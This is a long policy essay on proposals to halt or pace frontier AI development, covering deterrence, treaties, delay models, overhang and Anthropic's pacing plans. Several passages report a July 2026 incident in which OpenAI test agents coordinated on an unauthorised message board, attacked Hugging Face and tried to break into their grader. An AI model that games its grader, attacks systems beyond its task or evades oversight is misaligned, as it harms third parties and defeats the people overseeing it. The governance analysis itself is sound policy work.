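Force could stop a project faster. Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a deterrence scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state made a bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, attack power supplies or data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the AI powers are already in roughly this situation, because large data centres are easy to damage and hard to defend.

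The scheme has the great advantage of requiring no treaty and little trust. It also lets the follower respond to a breakout by the leader, which the follower could hardly match through its own research. A Chinese government that doubted American promises might find this reassuring.

The main weakness of deterrence by sabotage is that a government must know when to act. Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. With AI, it would have to strike before the rival's project succeeded, relying on intelligence about what the rival's model could do or would soon be able to do. If it acted too early, it would attack a project that posed no such threat. If the decisive advance came from new methods running in ordinary data centres, it might not notice at all. Sabotage may also only delay the project, since copies of the weights and the researchers'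 knowledge would survive.

The milder attacks are the most plausible. States already break into each other's networks, and a cyberattack that spoils a few weeks of training is deniable and unlikely to start a war. But a government determined to break the halt could repair the damage and improve its security. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would do more lasting damage, but it would be an act of war against a nuclear power. A government would probably threaten this only if it thought its rival's success would be about as bad as losing a war, and even then the rival might not believe the threat.

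Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest ways to reduce the danger, such as explaining in advance which actions would provoke which response, building large data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections. These precautions are sensible, but inspections require much of the cooperation the scheme was supposed to do without, and a data centre far from any city may seem a more acceptable target.

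### Could a coalition enforce a halt without everyone?

Even if the United States and China both stopped, a developer elsewhere could catch up, perhaps within the couple of years Scher and colleagues estimated. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling the chip supply could prevent this without persuading every government to sign an agreement.

The argument depends on the fact that few places can make advanced chips. If the coalition included the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and their main partners, no outsider could buy new chips in quantity or build a modern chip factory. Members would keep their chips under supervision, so outsiders could not rent them for forbidden work. Chips that outsiders already owned would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

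Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for permitted uses, and poorer members would receive technical help and pay less towards monitoring. Countries that stayed out could lose access to chips and raw materials, and members would ban imports of their AI services. The treaty's research ban would also apply to members' citizens abroad, so researchers who moved to continue banned work would risk arrest. If a country still came close to building superintelligence, the coalition would move from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware. Before leaving the treaty, a member would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters.

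This is a convincing plan for dealing with most countries. Few could train a frontier model with the chips they have, and nearly all depend on trade with America or China. Threats against them would be more believable than threats between the two powers, because the coalition could carry them out with much less harm to itself.

MIRI acknowledges that the plan has a time limit, because better algorithms could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips. It thinks this would take a country with little compute many years, which is plausible if the research ban works. But if the compute needed for a given model kept falling tenfold a year, a hundredfold advantage would be gone in two years. Another gap is that an outsider could start from a model with public weights.

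A coalition of other countries also cannot substitute for China's consent. MIRI treats both the United States and China as necessary members. If China stayed out, it would keep its large stock of chips, its own growing chip industry and companies that trail the American leaders by only about six months. American allies could slow it down, as they already do through export controls, but they could not force it to halt by denying it chips.

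### What governments have said and done

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower frontier development. Companies that are behind can easily suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown to preserve their lead, and Salib and Goldstein's point about second place applies to any such call. Vague calls also leave it unclear whether the leader would give up anything in return, such as its chip controls.

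AI was already high on the agenda before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted little agreement, and they were largely right. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline.

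The channel could help if an AI system caused damage across a border, or if one government mistook an accident for an attack. It could also make a false alarm less dangerous during a future halt. But the agreement does not limit what either country may develop, so a government can comply fully without slowing development.

Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This promise is more definite, but it concerns the use of AI in war. He said the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement, but he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

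Trump told other leaders at the Shenzhen summit that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He said the United States would oppose "anything to control and stifle SI", his term for super intelligence. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he rejected. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "robust" regulation, while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the word as "globalist". The second version would leave more room for American rules, but neither leaves much room for a treaty. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) adds that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. In Gan's model, a pause benefits a president who sees no such danger only by saving development costs.

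Xi's language is more cautious. At the Shenzhen talks he called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay suggests that senior party members take the danger seriously, which matters a great deal if shared fear makes a halt possible. But it doesn't commit the government to anything, and at the Shenzhen talks Xi also urged other countries to adopt AI more widely.

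Wider diplomacy has not produced limits either. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Neither the United States nor China signed. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera. He cannot bind either power, and both can veto Security Council resolutions.

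The two governments have promised each other to talk, to report incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but neither has made a specific commitment about frontier development. The only measures with legal force are American chip controls, which restrict Chinese development but not American. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Exchanging lists of large data centres would be a modest first commitment, and it would make a halt cheaper to monitor if they later decided on one.

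## What would the time be worth, and how would a halt end?

Getting the United States and China to halt frontier development would take a lot of effort. That effort is worthwhile only if people can use the time to make AI safer and the way the halt ends doesn't undo the benefit. Both conditions depend on when the halt begins.

### Would a year help more now than in 2023?

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares trying to make them safer with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models. He believes that if slowing down gave them even another year or two before AI reached critical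 capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been speeding up its own development. In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He still rejects a halt and wants companies to improve their models more slowly, but his argument about the value of time applies to a halt as well as a slowdown.

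Amodei is probably right about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time in 2023 for work that doesn't require an advanced model. For example, chips with secure location reporting take an estimated two to five years to develop. If work on them had begun in 2023, they might be nearly ready. But this work didn't require a halt to training, so it is a better argument for early preparation than for an early pause.

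Others doubt that a year or two is enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years, because researchers are not close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI (make it do what people intend). Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used. The group's modelling also suggests that a halt can gain much less time than it lasts. The group estimates that delaying one pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate.

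### The 2023 debate

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good, held a week-long debate on pausing AI. Most participants thought AI could cause a catastrophe, but none defended a plain six-month pause.

Some wanted an earlier and longer halt. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) agreed with David Manheim that the world needed to pause large training runs and could not delay its response. Both wanted a multilateral agreement that included countries and international companies. Such agreements take years to negotiate, so anyone who waits for proof of danger may get one too late.

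Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Her main argument was that engineers make complex systems safe through feedback, by noticing failures, correcting them and checking the result, and that a pause would have left safety researchers with nothing more powerful than GPT-4 to study. She said that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose model to study and worked mostly on theory, which achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas. She also thought alignment and capabilities research were almost inseparable, so a ban on one would stall the other.

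Belrose was optimistic about alignment if development continued. Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which they cannot do with a brain. Training adjusts those numbers to improve performance, and she expected it to remove any secret plan to harm people, since such a plan would not improve the model's score. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents tried to break into their grader, weakens this argument because training can reward that kind of cheating if nobody notices it.

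She also distinguished an ideal pause from one that governments might impose, which she expected to cover only some Western countries. In her view, illegal laboratories would rent hardware abroad, the least cautious researchers would work for companies elsewhere, and legal companies would find loopholes. Political pressure to end the pause quickly would grow as other countries caught up.

Supporters replied that they wanted a pause as a stop-gap until stronger international regulation was in place. In the comments, Belrose answered that calling it a stop-gap did not mean an international agreement would follow. Three years later, there is still no agreement, though nobody has tried using a pause to get one.

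Other participants accepted much of her argument about feedback and proposed a conditional pause, to begin only when tests revealed dangerous abilities. Researchers would then have a highly capable model to study, and the test results would help win support for stopping. This answers the complaint about GPT-4 well, and a halt in December 2026 would leave researchers with much better models than GPT-4 anyway. But a conditional pause requires tests that can detect dangerous abilities in time.

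### How long is it worth waiting?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate the best delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He considers only people alive today, who can expect to live another 40 years on average. He assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise their remaining life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 per cent, because (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is about 40. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

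Waiting can improve the odds, but some people die in the meantime. Let p be the risk of catastrophe from launching immediately, and g the share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes. The best delay in Bostrom's basic model is

ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)] / r years,

where r = −ln(1 − g), and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the result is negative, it is best not to wait. The formula gives these delays:

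| Risk if launched now | 10% of remaining risk removed each year | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Amodei's year or two would suit someone who thinks the risk is moderate and safety research is quick, while someone who thinks the risk is high and research is slow would want Lifland's many years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how fast safety research can go, which nobody has measured.

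The formula's death rate biases it towards haste. It assumes that 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, of people die each year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. With the lower rate, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk that halves every year rises from 2.6 to 4.3 years. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the best delay is somewhere between those two figures.

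A larger objection is that the calculation ignores future generations. Someone who cares about them would accept a much longer delay, because extinction would prevent all their lives. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that his narrow viewpoint was the correct one, only that it might be part of a more complete view.

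### Stopping late, and the risk of stopping too late

In his more detailed model, Bostrom favours a late pause because once a system can do general human-level work, researchers can test it directly and use it to help with safety research. He expects safety research to progress very rapidly for weeks or months and fast for about another year, with diminishing returns after that. He advises moving quickly until the capability exists, then pausing for months or a few years before putting it to full use.

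This assumes that a company can hold such a system for a while without much danger. OpenAI was still testing the agents that caused the July incident, and a system good enough to help with safety research could also build its own successor. Thieves might steal its weights. Even if none of this happened, rivals would soon catch up.

A leader that stops alone can therefore pause only for as long as its lead lasts, perhaps six months, or a year if its rivals progress more slowly without it. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The pause is probably too short for Amodei, and certainly too short for Lifland. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were equally advanced as dangerous systems came near, they might both suspend large training runs for a limited time while inspectors checked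 that their biggest data centres were idle.

Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Amodei, by contrast, said at the end of November that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", and that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first.

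Stopping too early is also politically risky. Bostrom warns that if a pause seems pointless, people will be less willing to accept another when it would help. But nobody can identify the last safe moment in advance, so waiting for it is risky too. The best compromise is to negotiate and build inspection systems early, and to stop when models are capable enough to be worth studying but still need people to build their successors. If Amodei is right about how quickly AI is taking over its own development, the time to stop is now or very soon.

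### The jump when a halt ends

Unused chips and methods can build up during a halt and allow a sudden jump in capability afterwards. This overhang was central to Belrose's case because she thought almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps, which leave little time to correct failures.

For example, suppose a company trains its best model for 90 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run uses about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training then stops for two years, but the company keeps buying chips to serve its existing models, and the number it owns doubles every six months, as in Gan's example. When the halt ends, it has 1.6 million chips and can use 16 times as much compute in its first 90-day run. If researchers have also cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the company gains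 another factor of nine, and the new model has 144 times the effective compute of the old one.

Without the halt, the company could have reached the same level by the same date, but it would have built several models on the way and could have learned from their failures.

| What happens during the halt | Jump after six months | Jump after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips double every six months; efficiency triples each year | 3.5 times | 144 times |
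| Chips double every six months; efficiency rises 1.5-fold each year | 2.4 times | 36 times |
| Chips double every year; efficiency rises 1.5-fold each year | 1.7 times | 9 times |
| No new chips; efficiency rises 1.5-fold each year | 1.2 times | 2.3 times |

The jump is modest after six months even if nothing else changes, but very large after two years unless the halt also slows research and chip purchases. Belrose reached her figure of 16 differently, by assuming that chips would become 16 times better value over ten years. Her estimate leaves out larger budgets, so it understates how quickly an overhang can grow during an investment boom.

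A halt would probably reduce chip purchases somewhat, since companies would have no new training runs to prepare for. But they would still need chips to serve their customers, and a known end date would give them a reason to stockpile. Holden Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) describes an ideal pause that would also stop companies from building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs. This would remove most of the overhang, but it would cost the chip industry and people who use chips for other things much more.

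Governments could also lift the limit gradually. If they let training compute rise fourfold each year, the company in the example would need two more years to use all its chips, and would again build intermediate models. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage such a careful exit, especially with rivals catching up. Her doubt is reasonable if those rivals are outside the agreement, but if they have joined it, the inspectors who checked the halt could also check the gradual exit.

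### What a halt would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and each year of delay would leave more families in that position. About 62 million people die each year. If future AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in roughly six million more deaths. Slow clinical trials do not change this estimate much, because each cure would still arrive a year later. But researchers could keep using existing models, so a one-year halt might delay medical progress by less than a year.

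Supporters of a halt can point out that extinction puts more lives at stake than delay does. With more than eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to over 80 million expected deaths. Even if AI would have prevented every death during a one-year halt, the halt would save lives overall if it lowered that risk by about one percentage point. The argument depends on the halt lowering the risk by that much, and a badly run halt might raise it.

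The economic cost is harder to estimate. Existing models would remain available, but companies have built data centres expecting better models, and Bostrom lists a recession among the possible results.

How much a halt would harm safety research depends on what it forbids. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, researchers could still study existing models but could not see how larger ones fail. Work on better training methods might need official permission, and Belrose expected such approvals to slow safety research as drug regulators slow medicine. A short halt would do little harm, because researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models. The longer it lasted, the more their work would resemble the theorising Belrose criticised.

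A halt would also give power to whoever enforced it. Belrose thought a global authority strong enough to enforce one would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Manheim replied that no arms treaty had led to that, and that the usual problem with treaties is that they are too weak. But none of those treaties required monitoring what ordinary people do with their computers, and a very long halt eventually might. Bostrom sees a more immediate danger in a halt that exempts national security work, because research would move to the military, where there is less public oversight.

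The leading company could gain power too, since a halt would preserve its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason to let someone else decide when a halt begins and ends, though it does not make Amodei's argument wrong.

### Ending by date, by test or by vote

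Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for exit rules in treaties on arms and the environment, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None of them includes conditions for ending the treaty once its purpose is met. They mainly deal with members that want to leave early. Finke therefore compares rules by which governments would raise a cap on training compute in steps. Finke gives the most weight to whether a rule reflects the real danger, followed by whether it respects national sovereignty, whether everyone can see that it has been met, and whether it has worked before.

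A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but the halt would end whether or not AI had become safer. Companies that expected the agreement to lapse would spend the final months preparing to restart, which would enlarge the overhang. They would also know when to lobby against renewal.

A good safety test would reflect the danger much better, if someone could write one. Finke describes a trial in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system. They often did, but no tester succeeded in all ten test cases. In a challenge open to anyone, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A government that had relied on the first result would have raised the cap too soon.

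Repeated tests could rule out the most dangerous systems without showing that the rest are safe. In a model by Bostrom, the chance that a system fails a test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. If nothing about the system changed between tests, one with an 80 per cent risk would pass three in a row less than 1 per cent of the time, but one with a 20 per cent risk would pass about half the time.

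Scher and colleagues would require, among other conditions, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. The difficulty then becomes choosing the experts rather than designing a test. The 2025 superintelligence statement has the same problem. Finke also considers waiting for a period without AI accidents. Such a period would be weak evidence because it would reflect only the models that the agreement still allowed. Someone who wanted to prolong the halt could also cause an accident deliberately.

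If governments vote on when to end the halt, they keep control and can consider all the evidence, but they will also vote according to their interests. A country that is behind might want the halt to continue until it has more chips, and a country that is ahead might want to end it before then.

Finke recommends combining the three methods. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose safety conditions for raising the cap. If members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This would give experts time to develop tests that nobody can write today. But cooperation lasts only about 19 months in Gan's example. And if the stock of chips kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. A halt that long would need limits on chips as well as on training.

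A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and he wants members to have time to respond if an outsider starts building one. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause, because countries have used such clauses to leave earlier treaties. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

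The rule for a deadlocked vote may matter more than any of these details. If everyone must agree to renew the cap, any member that wants to race can end the halt by refusing, but if everyone must agree to lift it, one member can make a temporary halt permanent, which Bostrom also fears. A safer default would raise the cap by a small fixed amount each year until members agreed on something else, so that no country could get everything it wanted by blocking agreement.

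## Can development be slowed without being stopped?

Governments could use a compute cap that rises a little each year to end a halt, or adopt one without halting development first. The second option would be a form of pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities improve while development continues. Companies could keep training and selling models, so users and investors would lose less than under a halt, and fewer unused chips and methods would accumulate. However, pacing is harder to check than a halt, because inspectors can see whether a data centre is idle, but a company working at half speed looks much like one working at full speed from outside.

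### What changed in 2026

In 2023 the case for slowing down rested mostly on forecasts. By the summer of 2026 its supporters could also cite things that had already happened.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's systems. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that counting lines overstates the gain. A more informative test, which the company repeats with each new model, is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026.

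People still chose the goals. Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen badly, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about a fifth of the time.

METR, an AI testing group, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. AI is probably speeding up AI research,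 but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

The other event was a security failure. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

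Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thinks the incident should still be taken seriously. He also thinks it shouldn't be treated as one company's failure, because milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

### What the employees and Amodei proposed

Later that month, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI. They write that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace AI development.

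The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably helped it attract so many senior people. Some wanted to go further, including John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, who wrote that laboratories should start designing mechanisms for slowing down before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing development would work only if it was international and that a bad version could make things worse.

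Amodei's September essay proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside examiners who would have ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately.

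In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law, based on five principles, for companies at or near the frontier. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists the principles alongside Anthropic's voluntary measures, which the company calls experiments.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic has done so far |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally; disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
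| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders; power to block release, training or internal use | Outside reviews by METR, which cannot block anything |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outside examiners | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next | A wait of 14 days |
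| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past set capability levels without matching gains in safety and security | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks; paused general release of new frontier models |

Embedded evaluators matter most for enforcement because they could detect breaches of all the other rules. Amodei bases the idea on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the largest banks. This kind of supervision has limits. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but they did not make the bank fix them in time.

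Evaluators also need to be free to publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, especially if the aim is to slow the field down, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. Giving a government agency access to the unredacted version would solve much of this problem.

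### How a waiting period would work

The speed limit is the newest of Amodei's proposals. It is based on the observation that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, is a matter of degree. Companies have used models for years to speed up calculations or filter data, and nobody proposes to ban that. Amodei thinks no company should allow the other extreme, in which a model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding.

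Amodei would bar a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" from helping to improve future frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially.

The effect of such a rule would grow as AI research sped up. If each model helps to build the next, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. The wait hardly matters if a new generation takes half a year to build, but it would become the main limit on the feedback loop if automation cut that time to two weeks.

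A delay needs a defined starting point. Anthropic's version runs from the end of training, for each model that "advances the frontier". But training has no obvious end, because developers save many intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and keep refining the model afterwards. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a more precise trigger. The wait would start when the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact weights. Until the wait was over, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The required wait might be 10 days at first and later rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a harmful model already causing damage.

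Much work could continue during the wait. Anthropic lets its staff use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, and its capability researchers can still use older models. Under annawang's rule, the developer could also keep training the model while it waits. Forbidding that training would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better methods would accumulate without being used.

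The simplest way for a company to evade the rule would be to build a series of models, each slightly better than the one before, and argue that none was significantly more capable. To prevent this, annawang would compare each checkpoint with the last model that had completed its wait, so that small gains add up. That still depends on good measurements, and METR's researchers find that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

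A company could also pass off capability research as safety research. Or it could have the new model produce training data for an older one, which would then do the research with some of the new model's skill. A well-drafted law would cover the new model's outputs as well as its direct use.

Embedded evaluators could look for both tricks in the records of which model did which job, but they would need access to nearly all internal use, including the most secret projects. Staff might also help them, since more than a thousand have signed a letter in favour of pacing. A waiting period is therefore reasonably enforceable if a company admits evaluators, but almost unenforceable otherwise.

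### How much time it would gain

Two analyses have applied the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to Amodei's proposal. Lifland looked at when AI would fully automate AI research and when it could do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked at when superintelligence would arrive.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
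|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

The gains are small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström makes a simpler estimate, which assumes six more generations of models and no progress at all during each wait. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, he gets a total delay of 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure, and still considers it hopelessly inadequate.

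The agreement between the two analyses is weak evidence because they share a model whose results are very uncertain. Lifland also assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's wording. Even so, the estimated delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain from pacing. To gain that much time, an agency would have to make the wait several times longer, or the other four principles would have to provide most of the delay.

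Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. This would slow work with old models as well as new ones, and an evaluator could measure the computing power used without judging how capable a model is. But companies would again have to separate research from everything else they do with their chips. Amodei's fifth principle is harder to apply, because someone would have to decide whether safety had improved enough to justify the next model. Lifland accepts that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but doubts that the science of risk assessment can yet support a whole system of pacing.

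Anthropic's own wait of 14 days is much shorter than the one it recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the gap as a sign of pressure from competitors and investors. Amodei said the company might lengthen its wait over time. Anthropic's other measures are probably a greater burden. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, is transferring more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

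Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence about the effect of a longer delay, but it suggests that companies have some room to slow down before shareholders object.

### Promises to stop at a danger level

Companies have voluntarily tried something like Amodei's fifth principle before. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, under which it would not continue developing a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16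 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

These promises were appealing because a company could make them years ahead, when they required no sacrifice, and would have to pause only if the danger arose.

The promises became weaker as models grew more capable. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. In June it said it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The reasoning is understandable, since a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But it makes a pause depend on what competitors do,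 not only on how dangerous the models are, and no company has to pause until the others do.

A company that polices its own thresholds can also interpret them in its own favour. Anthropic's framework includes an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Informed parties can disagree in good faith about whether the same models have crossed a threshold, so a law that relies on thresholds has to say who decides. Around the time of the 2025 Paris summit, Anthropic itself argued that governments should enforce the transparency of such frameworks and help outsiders measure the risks.

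### Pausing together, and antitrust law

If companies will stop only when their rivals do, they need a way to stop together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposed one in 2023, called *Coordinated Pausing*. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and tell the others, who would pause related work. The companies would then analyse the danger and add safeguards, and each would resume only when it met agreed safety conditions.

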